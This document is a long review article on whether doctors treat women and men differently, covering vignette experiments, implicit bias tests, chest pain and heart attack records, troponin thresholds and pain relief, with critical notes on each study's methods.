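The difference was wider for 55-year-olds than for 75-year-olds, as one would expect if doctors were using their knowledge of how common the disease is. Maserejian, Lutfey and McKinlay (2009) call this "statistical discrimination" and designed an experiment with 256 primary care doctors to test whether it explains the lower certainty about women. Lower certainty about a 55-year-old woman can be correct, and whether it justifies fewer tests depends on the action threshold. But reliance on averages does not excuse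 these doctors for asking women less often than men about smoking, which they did in all three countries. A woman who smokes has a higher risk than the average woman, and a doctor who doesn't ask can't take that into account.

Some differences did not follow the stereotype. British doctors were more likely to ask the man about his psychological state and the woman about her general health.

For *The influence of patient and doctor gender on diagnosing coronary heart disease*, a team led by Ann Adams interviewed 112 of the British and American doctors, asking them to recall their thinking after they had watched a filmed patient. Age is one of the strongest risk factors for heart disease in both sexes, but Management in Practice, a trade publication, reported that 81% of the male doctors counted it as a factor for male patients and 63% for female patients. Female doctors also considered age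 less often for women, and their gap was wider, at 91% and 50%.

### What implicit tests predict about decisions

The most common timed test of unconscious associations is the implicit association test, in which people sort words and names with two keys. Someone has an implicit association between men and risk if they respond faster when men's names, rather than women's, share a key with words for risk taking.

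Daugherty, Blair and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Gender Bias and the Use of Cardiovascular Tests Among Cardiologists*, gave 503 cardiologists tests of this kind for strength and for risk taking. Most associated both traits with men. The researchers also gave each cardiologist a two-part case of a patient with chest pain, whose sex they assigned at random. The second part included an abnormal exercise treadmill test.

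The cardiologists judged the man and the woman about equally likely to have coronary disease, both before and after the treadmill result, but more of them rated angiography highly useful for the man. Before the result, 19.7% did so for him and 9.8% for her. Afterward, the figures were 73.7% and 64.3%. More of them saw high value in another stress test for the woman (32.8%, against 24.3% for the man).

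On average, the cardiologists gave the man and the woman the same probability of disease, so that estimate cannot explain why they favored angiography more for him and another stress test more for her. One possible reason for giving her another stress test is that exercise ECGs are less accurate in women, but a cardiologist who distrusted her abnormal result for that reason should also have given her a lower probability of disease. The gap in angiography could come from a belief that the procedure is riskier for women, or from a stereotype. It was wider among cardiologists who associated risk taking more strongly with men, which supports the second explanation. Perhaps they felt that an invasive procedure suited a man better. Daugherty and colleagues concluded that implicit bias accounted for some of the difference but not all of it. The preference for another stress test did not vary with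 the cardiologists' implicit bias scores.

Only 9.3% of the eligible cardiologists replied, and 87% of the respondents were men. The result also needs more support before anyone uses such a test to predict how a particular doctor will behave. Most of the studies in Meidert and colleagues' review that combined such a test with vignettes found both a biased association and a difference in decisions, but this shows only that the two occur in the same group of clinicians. For the test to predict decisions, clinicians with higher scores must also show a wider gap between their decisions for men and for women, as the cardiologists did for angiography.

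Evidence from real care is even weaker. One project in the review tested 210 care providers for associations about race and then examined their patients' records. The providers had strong negative associations with Black and Hispanic people, but those with stronger bias treated high blood pressure no differently. Black patients did give them lower ratings, however. The scores may therefore predict how a clinician behaves towards patients better than what the clinician prescribes, at least where treatment follows a routine. It is unclear whether this also holds for sex.

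### A heart attack after surgery

Guethoff, Kraft and colleagues (2024), in *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms*, tested German surgeons with an online case. A nurse wakes the surgeon at night about a 62-year-old patient who is in pain after an operation. The patient smokes, is obese and has high blood pressure. The survey asked what the surgeon was thinking, then gave more and more clues that the patient was having a heart attack.

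In answer to the opening question, 75 of 135 surgeons (55.6%) listed a heart attack for the man and 16 of 50 (32.0%) for the woman. Surgeons chose to investigate rather than reassure in 94% of the male cases and 76% of the female ones. After seeing all the clues, 85.7% had named a heart attack for the man and 80.4% for the woman, a difference that could be due to chance. The main difference was that surgeons were slower to think of a heart attack in the woman, a delay that would matter in a real case.

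However, the unequal numbers of surgeons, 135 and 50, are a sign of a serious problem. The website assigned the cases at random and in equal shares, but 13.9% of the people who received the male case began to answer it, compared with 7.1% for the female case. Something about the cases affected whether people began to answer, so those who did may have differed between the two groups in how alert they were to heart attacks. Random assignment therefore no longer guarantees a fair comparison, and nobody can tell which way this pushed the result.

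The sample is also unusual, because 79.5% of the participants were women, while men outnumber women by about three to one in most surgical specialties. The researchers recruited through the largest German network of female surgeons and by writing to 26 clinics. Female surgeons were more likely than male surgeons to put a heart attack first, whatever the patient's sex (43% against 23%). Those who join such a network and answer the survey may know more about the subject than their colleagues. A representative group might show a larger gap, but with only 42 male participants, the study is too small to show this.

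### Null and contrary results

Some experiments find no difference. Meidert and colleagues list a 2015 study by Dy and colleagues, in which 113 physicians made the same recommendations about surgery whatever the patient's race or gender. The study could probably have detected only a large difference, because its sample was smaller than each national group in the three-country experiment. But journals and researchers may be less inclined to publish findings of no difference, so there may be more of them than the literature shows. Of the 45 vignette studies of all kinds of bias in the review, 38 found a difference in clinicians' decisions in at least one comparison, and 21 found none in at least one comparison.

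A recent experiment had mixed results. *Gender bias in the clinical reasoning steps of medical students* (Le Boudec, Potarca and colleagues, 2026) used a compulsory practical exam at the University of Lausanne, in which 105 fifth-year students examined an actor. Fifty-five saw a woman and 50 saw a man. The script was the same for both, and the patient was a 57-year-old smoker with lung disease and a history of anxiety who had lost 10 kg in six months. The correct diagnosis, lung cancer, was suspected by 76.4% of the students who saw the woman and 78.0% of those who saw the man.

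The students reached that answer differently for women and men. They asked 54.6% of the women and 74.0% of the men about alcohol. Male students listened to the hearts of 56.5% of the women and 86.4% of the men, while female students showed no such gap. When presenting the case, students mentioned anxiety and fatigue about twice as often for women (49.1% against 24.0%). But they ordered laboratory tests for 63.6% of the women and 26.0% of the men, so women did not always get less care.

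The team compared dozens of items, some in groups of just over 20 students, so a few of these differences are probably due to chance, but the gap in laboratory tests is too large for that. All the students had taken part in training on gender and medicine and knew that an examiner was watching, which may have kept the diagnoses equal. Weight loss in a long-term smoker also points strongly to cancer, and a stereotype has less room to affect the diagnosis when the evidence is this clear.

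For pain, one large study points the other way. Gleichgerrcht and Decety (2014), in *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, showed 1,199 South American physicians short films of six men and six women with pained expressions. The physicians rated the women's pain as slightly more intense. The difference was about a sixth of a standard deviation, about the same as the gap between less and more experienced physicians, and was larger among female physicians.

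This counts against a simple claim that doctors see less pain in women. But each film showed a different person, and the women's faces may have expressed more pain. The physicians also did not have to choose a treatment, and someone can see a woman's pain as intense and still discount it. *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain*, a systematic review, found that students think women are more sensitive to pain but also inclined to exaggerate it. A student with both beliefs could give a woman's pain a high rating and then prescribe less for it.

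### What a fixed script leaves out

Schulman and colleagues cite two studies in which doctors' assessments of written cases agreed closely with their assessments of similar patients in person. In the three-country experiment, between 81% and 91% of the doctors in each country considered the filmed patient typical of those they saw. Doctors therefore seem to take invented cases seriously, but a 10-point gap in an experiment may not be a 10-point gap in a clinic.

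The gap could be smaller in practice. A vignette contains few facts, so the stated sex carries more weight than it would for a doctor who has known the patient for years. Real care also gives doctors more chances to correct a mistake, as the extra clues did for the German surgeons. But the gap could also be larger, because Meidert and colleagues describe research in which fatigue, time pressure and heavy workload make clinicians fall back on stereotypes, and a surgeon answering an online survey is under much less strain than one who has just been woken by a nurse. Vignettes also can't measure harm, because the patients are invented.

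The identical script also has a drawback, because it removes any difference in how women and men describe their illness, and such a difference might affect the doctor in a real consultation. Andersson, Salander and colleagues (2008) tested for such a difference in *Is it possible to identify patient's sex when reading blinded illness narratives?* They took 81 letters in which Swedish patients described how they learned that they had cancer, and removed every sign of the writer's sex. Then 130 students of medicine and psychology guessed whether a man or a woman had written each letter. They were right 61.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. So women and men do write about illness somewhat differently, but the writer's sex was hard to identify from most letters.

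Readers' mistakes followed gender stereotypes. One woman's two-sentence letter described only a cough, a cold and bleeding from the rectum. Fifty-five of 60 readers thought a man had written it, and their reasons included its brevity and lack of emotion. All 61 readers of a long letter that mentioned tears, family and friends correctly thought a woman had written it.

Readers disagreed about whether a man or a woman had written other letters, and they cited the same words to support opposite guesses. One woman's letter seemed emotional and detailed to those who thought a woman had written it, and formal and factual to those who thought a man had. In another letter, the patient had waited a long time to see a doctor. Some students took this as a sign that the writer was a man, and others as a sign that she was a woman. If doctors read their patients in the same way, unequal care can begin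 with what a woman says or with how her doctor interprets it. An experiment with a fixed script can detect only the effect of the doctor's interpretation.

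## Patient records: chest pain and heart attack

Hospital records come from real consultations rather than scripted ones, so a gap in care between women and men may reflect stereotyping, a real difference in risk, or both. The most useful studies follow the patients afterwards to find out who was ill.

### Waiting times for adults under 55

Darcy Banco of New York University Langone Hospital and colleagues used a national US survey to compare 4,152 emergency visits for chest pain by adults aged 18 to 55 between 2014 and 2018. The first three rows below come from *Acute MI Workup in Emergency Departments Varies by Sex and Race*, TCTMD's news report on their 2022 paper, and the last row comes from PAINWeek.

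| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Rated at triage as needing immediate or emergency care | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Average wait for a doctor or other clinician | 48.1 minutes | 37.2 minutes |
| Had an ECG | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| Admitted or kept for observation | 12.4% | 17.9% |

After the team adjusted for clinical features, the gaps in triage and ECGs disappeared, but the gaps in waiting time and admission remained. HealthDay (2022) reports a hazard ratio of 1.15 for being seen, so at any moment a man who was still waiting was about 15% more likely to be seen than a woman who was still waiting. Men also had 40% higher odds of admission.

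Waiting times differed about as much by race as by sex. Women of color waited 57.8 minutes on average, men of color 44.0, white women 42.7 and white men 34.0. Black women also fared worst in Schulman's filmed cases.

Only 1.4% of the patients had a heart attack, too few for Banco's team to compare missed cases by sex. The survey did not follow patients after the visit. Bairey Merz, who did not take part in the study, told TCTMD that without data on outcomes, the longer waits "might have been appropriate care".

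### Longer waits and lower risk

Several newer studies do report patient outcomes. Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, linked the emergency records of 64,404 adults in Western Australia to later hospital admissions and deaths. Nurses there rate urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They rated 2.0% of the men and 0.9% of the women as 1, and 12.2% of the men and 14.3% of the women as 3 or 4. The difference persisted when the team matched women and men on age and other illnesses. But 9.2% of the men and 4.4% of the women had an acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days.

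Of the women who had one of these outcomes, 2.9% (41 of 1,411) had gone home from the emergency department, compared with 2.5% of the men (76 of 3,017). By this measure, doctors missed cases at about the same rate in both sexes. Among all patients whom doctors sent home, however, 0.28% of the women had such an outcome, compared with 0.56% of the men. The men sent home therefore had twice the risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors dismissed women's chest pain more readily.

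ReachMD's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care in a US ED Cohort* (2026) reports on 40,979 patients from 2021 at 25 US emergency departments that all followed the same troponin procedure. Among them, 2.4% of the women and 5.2% of the men died or had a heart attack within 30 days, while 14.9% of the women and 19.6% of the men had a stress test, CT scan or angiogram. Women had less than half the risk of men but were tested about three-quarters as often. After adjustment for heart disease and the first troponin result, women's odds of a test were 7% lower than men's, and their odds of death or a heart attack were 35% lower.

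*Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* (Manten, Hummel and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in urgency between women and men in Dutch telephone triage. The study covered 1,802 people who called an out-of-hours service about chest pain. Assistants there work through a fixed list of questions that leaves out the caller's sex. They sent an ambulance to about a third of both women and men, although acute coronary syndrome was less common in the women (5.4% against 8.5%). Of the patients who had it, 33 of 46 women and 34 of 53 men got the most urgent code. Manten and colleagues suggest that this approach is too cautious for women, but that judgment depends on how many unnecessary ambulances are acceptable to avoid missing one heart attack.

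Apart from deaths, these studies count only diagnosed outcomes. Doctors test women somewhat less than men, so the records probably miss a larger share of women's heart attacks, but this is unlikely to explain a twofold difference in risk.

*Sex differences in in-hospital mortality following a first acute myocardial infarction* covers 4,859 patients at three emergency departments, all of whom turned out to be having a heart attack. The women waited 63 minutes on average for a doctor and the men 43. Women's lower average risk cannot justify this delay, because every patient in the study was having a heart attack. Triage nurses rated the women as less urgent, and hospitals put 61% of them in a coronary or intensive care unit, compared with 72% of the men. The nurses could not know who was having a heart attack, and more of the women had symptoms other than chest pain. Among patients with such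 symptoms, women and men went to these units equally often.

Ambulance records from the Australian state of Victoria cover 256,901 calls for chest pain between 2015 and 2019, half of them for women, according to the medical news site the limbic. The American College of Cardiology's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care* (2023) reports that women were less likely than men to get aspirin, pain relief or an ECG before reaching hospital, or to see a doctor there within the target time. Women's overall death rate was lower than men's, as one would expect if fewer of them had heart disease. Among patients with ST elevation, the sign of a fully blocked artery, women's death rate was higher.

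### The claim that young women are "seven times" as likely to be sent home

Heart Sisters' *Heart attack misdiagnosis in women* (2009), a page on a heart attack survivor's blog, says that women under 55 were "seven times more likely to be misdiagnosed than their male counterparts" and that being sent home doubled the risk of dying. Articles about women's heart attacks often repeat the sevenfold figure.

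The figure comes from *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* (Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues, 2000). According to Relias Media's *Missed ED Diagnosis of Acute Coronary Syndrome*, the study used data from a trial of a diagnostic tool at 10 centres, with more than 10,000 patients who had chest pain or similar symptoms. Of these, 889 had a heart attack and 966 had unstable angina. Doctors mistakenly sent home 19 of the heart attack patients and 22 of those with unstable angina, or 2.2% of the two groups combined.

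Pope and colleagues then calculated which patients were more likely to be among those 41. For women under 55 the odds ratio was 6.7, which others rounded up to seven, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 32.5. If doctors send home 2% of comparable patients, an odds ratio of 6.7 means they send home 12% of the young women, and the interval gives a range from 3% to 40%. The study is good evidence that young women were at a disadvantage, but it gives only a rough idea of how large the disadvantage was. The result covers unstable angina as well as heart attacks.

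The doubled risk of dying is even less certain. *Failure to Admit Chest Pain Patients with Acute Ischemia*, a commentary on the study, gives a risk ratio for death of 1.9 for heart attack patients sent home, compared with those admitted. The confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 5.2, so the data are also compatible with no increase.

Larger studies found smaller gaps. Kaul and colleagues studied 54,134 patients at 101 emergency departments in one Canadian province (summarised in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Tips from Other Journals*). Women with a heart attack had 2.25 times the odds of going home that men had, but were no more likely to die within a year. A study of nearly 600,000 heart attack patients in England and Wales compared the first diagnosis in hospital with the final one. Women with a heart attack without ST elevation were 41% more likely than men to have had a wrong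 first diagnosis, according to Medical Xpress (2016). Both women and men with a wrong first diagnosis had about a 70% higher risk of death within 30 days.

Some mistakes happen before the patient reaches hospital. Researchers questioned about 3,000 heart attack patients aged 18 to 55, roughly two-thirds of them women, about this period. Similar shares of women and men had already sought care for their symptoms, and of these, 53% of the women and 37% of the men said they had been told that their heart was not the cause, The Washington Times (2018) reported. These figures rely on patients' memories, and patients who have since had a heart attack may remember a reassuring doctor too harshly. But that applies to men too, so it does not obviously explain the gap.

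### How often women with a heart attack have chest pain

Doctors often attribute missed heart attacks in women to "atypical" symptoms. *Gender disparities in coronary artery disease*, a 2025 review, cites a meta-analysis by van Oosterhout and colleagues of more than a million patients with acute coronary syndrome. Women had lower odds of chest pain than men (odds ratio 0.67). They were also less likely to sweat and more likely to have other symptoms, such as pain in the jaw, neck or back.

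An odds ratio of 0.67, like the 0.6 for angiography referrals, makes the difference between men and women seem larger than it is. In *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) recorded the main symptom of Scottish patients whose blood tests showed heart damage. Chest pain was the main symptom for 74% of the men and 66% of the women, an odds ratio of 0.68. It was the usual symptom in women as well, and an emergency department that took every woman's chest pain seriously would pick up most of their heart attacks.

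These percentages may be somewhat too high. A woman who arrives with nausea and never has a troponin test cannot be included in a study of heart attack patients. *Sex-Specific Thresholds for Cardiac Biomarkers* raises this objection to studies that recruit only people with suspicious chest pain, and notes that elderly women are the most likely to be left out.

Women and men differ little in how they describe the pain. *Sex differences in ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction patients* cites a European study of 2,495 patients in which the differences between women's and men's chest pain were too small to help with diagnosis. Bösner, Haasenritter and colleagues (2009), in *Gender differences in presentation and diagnosis of chest pain in primary care*, also found small differences among 180 German patients whose pain came from coronary heart disease. About 61% of the women and 64% of the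 men described pressure, and 31% of the women and 37% of the men were short of breath.

In the German data, however, 32% of the women with coronary disease also had a tense muscle in the chest wall, compared with 9% of the men. A tense muscle was good evidence against coronary disease in men, but a doctor who applied the same rule to women would wrongly reassure many who were ill.

### How much of the gap remains in German primary care

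The same German project offers the most direct test of whether differences in risk explain differences in care. Seventy-four family doctors enrolled every patient over 35 who had chest pain in 2005 and 2006. Six months later, a cardiologist, a family doctor and a researcher reviewed each case, and they agreed on a cause for 1,212 patients. Coronary disease had caused the pain in 13.0% of the women and 17.2% of the men.

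Bösner, Haasenritter and colleagues (2011), in *Gender bias revisited*, used these verdicts to judge the doctors' decisions. The doctors had ordered an exercise test for 4.1% of the women and 7.3% of the men, and had sent 2.9% of the women and 6.6% of the men to hospital. The table gives men's odds compared with women's, before and after two adjustments. The second adjustment uses the Marburg score, which counts signs of coronary disease such as pain that gets worse with exercise.

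| Odds ratio, men compared with women | Unadjusted | Adjusted for age, risk factors, past illness and final diagnosis | Adjusted for Marburg score and final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise test | 1.83 | 1.96 | 1.21 |
| Hospital admission | 2.39 | 3.45 | 2.30 |

The first adjustment does not shrink the gap. Men and women with the same age, risk factors and final diagnosis still got different care. The second removes most of the gap in exercise tests, and Bösner and colleagues conclude that doctors treat women and men alike when their symptoms are alike. They see the remaining problem as too much testing of men. Among patients without coronary disease, 7.3% of the men and 4.3% of the women had an exercise test. Among those with the disease, 28% of the men and 31% of the women got a test or a referral to a cardiologist.

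There are three reasons to doubt this. The Marburg score gives a point to men from the age of 55 but to women only from 65, so adjusting for it partly adjusts for sex itself. The doctors also recorded the symptoms, and a doctor who is less likely to suspect heart disease in a woman may ask her fewer questions about exertion. Finally, of the patients who needed urgent admission, doctors sent 18 of 37 men (49%) and 12 of 33 women (36%) to hospital. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect serious undertreatment, and the study is far too small to distinguish the two. Bösner and colleagues call their conclusions "rather hypothesis generating".

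A clear symptom without a diagnosis doesn't prove that doctors missed a disease. *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis* used US survey data from 2001 to 2020 and counted angina as "missed" if people reported it but had no diagnosis of angina or coronary disease. Women's odds of missed angina were 2.61 times men's. But the survey data didn't include artery scans, and women with angina are less likely than men with angina to have blocked arteries. Some of these women may have seen a doctor who correctly found no blockage.

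### Age, other illness and the type of coronary disease

Once doctors have diagnosed a heart attack, the gap in treatment between women and men is large and consistent. A team led by Tiberiu Pana followed 15,776 women and 31,287 men who went to hospital in Scotland with a heart attack between 2010 and 2016. Women were less likely to get the recommended treatment in hospital or preventive drugs afterwards, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Women in Scotland do not receive equal treatment to men*. Men still had a higher long-term death rate, but women's survival advantage was smaller than in the general population.

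Age alone can produce a gap like this. For example, doctors might order angiography for 80% of patients under 75 and 40% of older ones, regardless of sex. If 70% of the men but only 45% of the women are under 75, then 68% of the men and 58% of the women will get it. In Lee's trial, the average age of patients with heart damage was 75 for women and 68 for men. Older patients bleed more easily and more often have failing kidneys, which the dye used in angiography can harm, so some of the caution is medically sound.

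Other illness and the type of coronary disease have a similar effect. A heart attack usually starts when a fatty deposit in an artery breaks open and a clot forms on it, and a stent treats this kind of blockage. Women have attacks caused by a tear in the artery wall, disease of the smallest vessels or an illness that starves the heart of oxygen more often than men do. These patients have less blockage for doctors to reopen, and there is less trial evidence on which treatments work for them.

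Researchers can adjust for all this, which usually shrinks the gap without closing it. *Age and gender disparities in administration of opioid for cardiac chest pain* cites an estimate that gender disparity accounts for about a third of women's lower use of procedures to reopen arteries. But adjustment can also hide part of the disparity. Doctors often learn the type of heart attack from an angiogram. If they give women fewer angiograms, they will find fewer of the clots that call for a stent. A researcher who compares only patients with a proven clot will then leave out the women whom unequal testing harmed most.

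### Lower troponin limits for women

Troponin tests seemed to avoid these problems, because a blood test does not depend on how a patient describes her symptoms. Laboratories set the limit for heart damage at the 99th percentile, the level that only 1 in 100 healthy people exceeds. This limit is about twice as high for men as for women, partly because men have larger hearts. A single limit for everyone can therefore miss heart damage in women.

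Lee and colleagues tested separate limits for women and men in 48,282 patients at 10 Scottish hospitals. At first, doctors saw results from an older test with a single limit of 40 or 50 nanograms per litre, depending on the hospital. The hospitals then switched, in random order, to a more sensitive test with limits of 16 for women and 34 for men. The laboratories ran both tests throughout, so the team could identify patients whom only the new test detected.

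It found 1,470 additional women with heart damage and 301 additional men, increases of 42% and 6%. Most of the additional women were found because of the better test, not the separate limits. Of the 1,470, 901 had levels above 26, the single limit for the new test, and would have been found without a separate limit for women. The lower limit added the other 569. They deserved attention, since 13% of them had another heart attack or died of heart disease within a year, the same share as among the 901.

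Treatment increased after the change, but by about as much for men as for women:

| Patients with heart damage | Women, old test | Women, new test | Men, old test | Men, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angiography | 18% | 26% | 38% | 46% |
| Arteries reopened or bypassed | 10% | 15% | 26% | 34% |
| New statin (cholesterol drug) | 11% | 16% | 22% | 26% |

Part of the remaining gap reflects different illnesses. An expert panel attributed the heart damage to something other than poor blood supply in 38% of the women and 24% of the men, and no trials have established how to treat such patients. Age explains another part, but the gap also appeared among patients under 73. Among patients with a clot-type heart attack, doctors reopened or bypassed the arteries of 35% of the women and 57% of the men. Lee and colleagues list clinician bias as one possible cause, along with differences in the disease.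 They also acknowledge that the panel may have overlooked clot-type heart attacks in women because so few had an angiogram.

Reopening arteries also seemed to help women less. Men who had the procedure had about half the odds of another heart attack or death from heart disease within a year than untreated men had, but for women the odds ratio was 0.90, close to no effect. Because doctors chose whom to treat, this comparison cannot show whether more procedures would have helped the untreated women.

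The new limits did not improve women's outcomes in the first year. Before the change, about 18% of women with heart damage had another heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 17% after it, and the adjusted figures do not show a benefit. TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury* quotes an outside expert who argued that a more accurate test won't help unless doctors have a plan for the patients it identifies.

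The results at five years were better. In *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, Lee, Doudesis and colleagues (2023) studied the patients whom only the new test detected, 83% of whom were women. Before the change, 63.0% had a heart attack or died within five years, compared with 53.9% afterwards (adjusted hazard ratio 0.82). The benefit was clearest in patients whose heart damage did not come from poor blood supply, and doctors had not reopened more arteries in the newly detected group. A likely explanation is that abnormal results led doctors to keep these patients longer and look for other diseases. But the researchers did not report the five-year benefit separately for women, and the comparison is partly between earlier and later patients.

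*Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* cites a Swedish registry study of 12,489 patients in which separate troponin limits for men and women increased heart attack diagnoses in both sexes but had no major effect on outcomes. As of 2023, European and US guidelines had not adopted separate limits in their rapid procedures for ruling out a heart attack, according to *Sex Differences in the Diagnosis, Management, and Outcomes*. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin* describes a Canadian trial at 30 hospitals designed to test whether a lower limit for women improves their diagnosis, treatment and survival.

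### Deaths among younger women

Younger women die more often after a heart attack than men of the same age, so women's higher average age cannot fully explain their higher death rate. In 1999 Viola Vaccarino and colleagues reported that among 384,878 heart attack patients in a US registry, 16.7% of the women and 11.5% of the men died in hospital. Below the age of 50, women's death rate was more than twice men's. The gap narrowed with age and disappeared at around 75. Past illness, the severity of the attack and early treatment explained only about a third of the difference.

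Selection may explain more of the high death rate among young women. Heart attacks are rare in women under 50, so those who have one often have diabetes or another serious illness that the records describe poorly. If doctors also miss mild attacks more often in young women, the recorded cases will be the severe ones and the death rate will look higher than it is. Still, ACP Hospitalist's *Acute chest pain in women vs men treated differently* (2023) cites a study in which hospital deaths from heart attacks with ST elevation did not fall among US women aged 55 or under between 2008 and 2019.

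Delays that hospitals control have shrunk in at least some places. In the 2025 study of patients with ST elevation that cites the European work on chest pain, women waited only about 2.4 minutes longer than men for treatment, around 1% of the total time their hearts lacked blood. The study also cites research in which women's total delay remained longer because they took longer to reach care.

### The physician's gender

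In 2018, Brad Greenwood, Seth Carnahan and Laura Huang tested whether women having heart attacks survive more often with female doctors, as would be expected if male doctors' beliefs about women contribute to deaths. They used records of heart attack patients admitted to Florida hospitals between 1991 and 2010. According to TCTMD's summary, women and men died at similar rates when a female emergency physician treated them, but women died more often than men when the physician was male. The gap was smaller where male doctors worked alongside more female colleagues. The differences in survival were less than two percentage points, but would still mean many deaths across a country.

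The main objection is that these patients were not assigned to doctors at random, and hospital discharge records contain little about how ill they were on arrival. This can matter a lot. In a later study, also using Florida records, Greenwood, Huang and others found that Black newborns survived more often with Black doctors. When George Borjas and Robert VerBruggen reanalysed the data in 2024 and accounted for very low birth weight, the effect largely disappeared, because the smallest babies were more likely to have white doctors.

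The heart attack result is harder to explain by differences in how sick the patients were. If male doctors treated sicker patients, their male patients would die more often too. To produce the gap, the sickest women would have to end up with male doctors more often than the sickest men did. That could happen if, for example, some women who were well enough to choose asked for a female doctor, but patients rarely get to choose their doctor during a heart attack.

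## Patient records: pain, stroke, emergency triage and conditions overlooked in men

Heart disease dominates the research on unequal treatment, but men and women may also be treated unequally wherever a clinician has to decide how seriously to take a patient. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O’Malley, 2026), a review led from the University of St Andrews, found 41 studies from 2018 to 2023 that compared the care of real male and female patients. Of these, 15 were about heart disease and 26 came from the United States. A Spanish news report by Europa Press, *Una revisión de más de 1.100 estudios detecta diferencias en la atención* (2026), describes the review as covering more than 1,100 studies, but 1,112 is the number of search results before screening.

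Thirty-eight of the 41 studies were retrospective case series, which review the records of patients who have already been treated. Thirty-three of these found a statistically significant difference between women and men, as did 25 of the 29 that adjusted for several other factors at once. These counts probably overstate how common such differences are. Veenhuizen and O'Malley searched for terms such as "gender bias", "sexism" and "sex disparities", so they would have missed studies that compared treatments, found no difference and never used those words. Some of the 33 also found differences in women's favour, and 13 of the studies did not describe patients' other illnesses.

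The review does not pool the results, because the treatments have too little in common. The table shows some of those outside cardiology.

| Treatment | Women's odds compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Referral for deep brain stimulation (Parkinson's disease) | 0.51 |
| Deep brain stimulation after referral | 0.94, no significant difference |
| An operation, among older Canadian patients | 0.74 |
| Liver transplant, Europe | 0.78, adjusted |
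| Clozapine for schizophrenia that resists other drugs | 0.66, adjusted |
| Opioids from ambulance crews | 0.90, adjusted |
| Drugs for dementia | 1.71, adjusted |

The Parkinson's result resembles the one that led to the term "Yentl syndrome". Women who reached a specialist centre were about as likely as men to have the procedure, but doctors had referred fewer women. Among patients who did not have it, women were also more likely than men to have chosen not to.

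Liver transplants show how a gap between men and women can arise without any doctor's stereotype. Transplant centres have long ranked patients with a score based partly on creatinine, a waste product that comes from muscle. Women have less muscle on average, so a woman with the same creatinine level as a man often has worse kidneys. Using the same rule for both sexes was therefore unfair to women, because it often made them look less ill than they were. The US transplant system added points for women in 2023.

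Some kinds of care show no significant gap between women and men. A Dutch study of 19 measures of diabetes care found no significant difference in any of them, perhaps because diabetes clinics follow a fixed schedule of checks, so care depends little on a doctor's impression of the patient. In Chile, a comparison of waiting times for 16 conditions found that women waited longer for five and men for two, with no significant difference for the other nine.

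Very few of the studies mentioned a guideline that recommends different treatment by sex. Veenhuizen and O'Malley conclude that it is impossible to tell from the records whether the differences reflect sound judgment or unequal care. They plan to test whether generative AI systems show the same patterns, according to Europa Press.

### Painkillers in emergency care

No laboratory test measures pain, so clinicians have to decide how far to trust the patient's own rating, usually a number from 0 to 10. A stereotype can easily affect that decision. Mika Guzikevits and colleagues (2024), in *Sex bias in pain management decisions*, analysed 21,851 discharge notes for patients who came to emergency departments in Israel and the United States with pain. Doctors prescribed painkillers to women less often than to men, even when patients reported the same pain score. Both male and female doctors did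 this. Nurses were 10% less likely to write down a woman's pain score than a man's, and women spent about 30 minutes longer in the department.

The women and men may have had different causes of pain, which call for different drugs. To rule this out, the team gave 109 nurses a written case in which only the patient's sex differed, and the nurses rated the woman's pain as less intense. The South American physicians in Gleichgerrcht and Decety's experiment had rated women's pain as slightly more intense, but they were watching the faces of different people. The written case better isolates the effect of stated sex, though the group of nurses was much smaller than the group of physicians.

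Ambulance and hospital records show the same pattern. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (2026), an analysis of 106,888 helicopter rescue missions, reports that crews gave women fewer and weaker painkillers than men, although they had assessed both groups' pain as similar. Once treatment began, pain fell by about as much in women as in men, so the gap lies mainly in the decisions to start a painkiller and to move up to a stronger one. The researchers suggest that crews may worry more about side effects in women. Opioids do cause nausea more often in women, but crews can treat it with another drug.

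In *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* (2026), women waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for their first dose of painkiller. The women's pain scores, triage categories and final diagnoses were similar to the men's, so these don't explain the delay. Men were also more likely to get a painkiller by injection or drip, which was an opioid in 86% of cases.

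*Sex Disparities in Opioid Prescription and Administration on a Hospital Medicine Service* (2024) found that women on general hospital wards received more opioids in total than men. But the women also reported more pain, more often had cancer or another painful diagnosis, and were more often taking opioids before they arrived. After adjustment for such differences, women were less likely than men to receive an opioid and got smaller amounts. Doctors prescribed similar amounts of opioids for women and men to take home.

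None of these studies establishes how much pain relief patients should have received. Opioids are addictive and can slow breathing, so the men may have received too much. The 16-minute delay is harder to justify, because patients who will get a painkiller anyway gain nothing by waiting.

### When bias in pain care appears

Bernardes and Samulowitz (2026), in *On the contextuality of gender biases in pain care*, reviewed 66 articles, some of which found bias against women, some bias against men and some no bias. One review they cite found that women report more intense pain than men after surgery but receive less medication, though some of its studies found the opposite and others no difference. Clinicians are more likely to attribute chronic pain to psychological causes in women than in men, and they prescribe women fewer opioids and more antidepressants. However, a meta-analysis found that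 clinicians underestimate patients' pain in general, and more so when most of the patients are men.

Bernardes and Samulowitz explain these inconsistent results with a model in which clinicians hold learned beliefs about women and men, which often come to mind automatically. Whether these beliefs affect a decision depends on the patient's behaviour, the routines of the hospital or clinic and wider social attitudes. Clinicians can also set the beliefs aside and attend to the individual patient.

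The model is plausible, but it could fit almost any result unless researchers specify in advance when bias should appear. Bernardes and Samulowitz call the support for it preliminary. They also excluded many articles that did not address variation in bias, so the 66 they included cannot show how often bias occurs.

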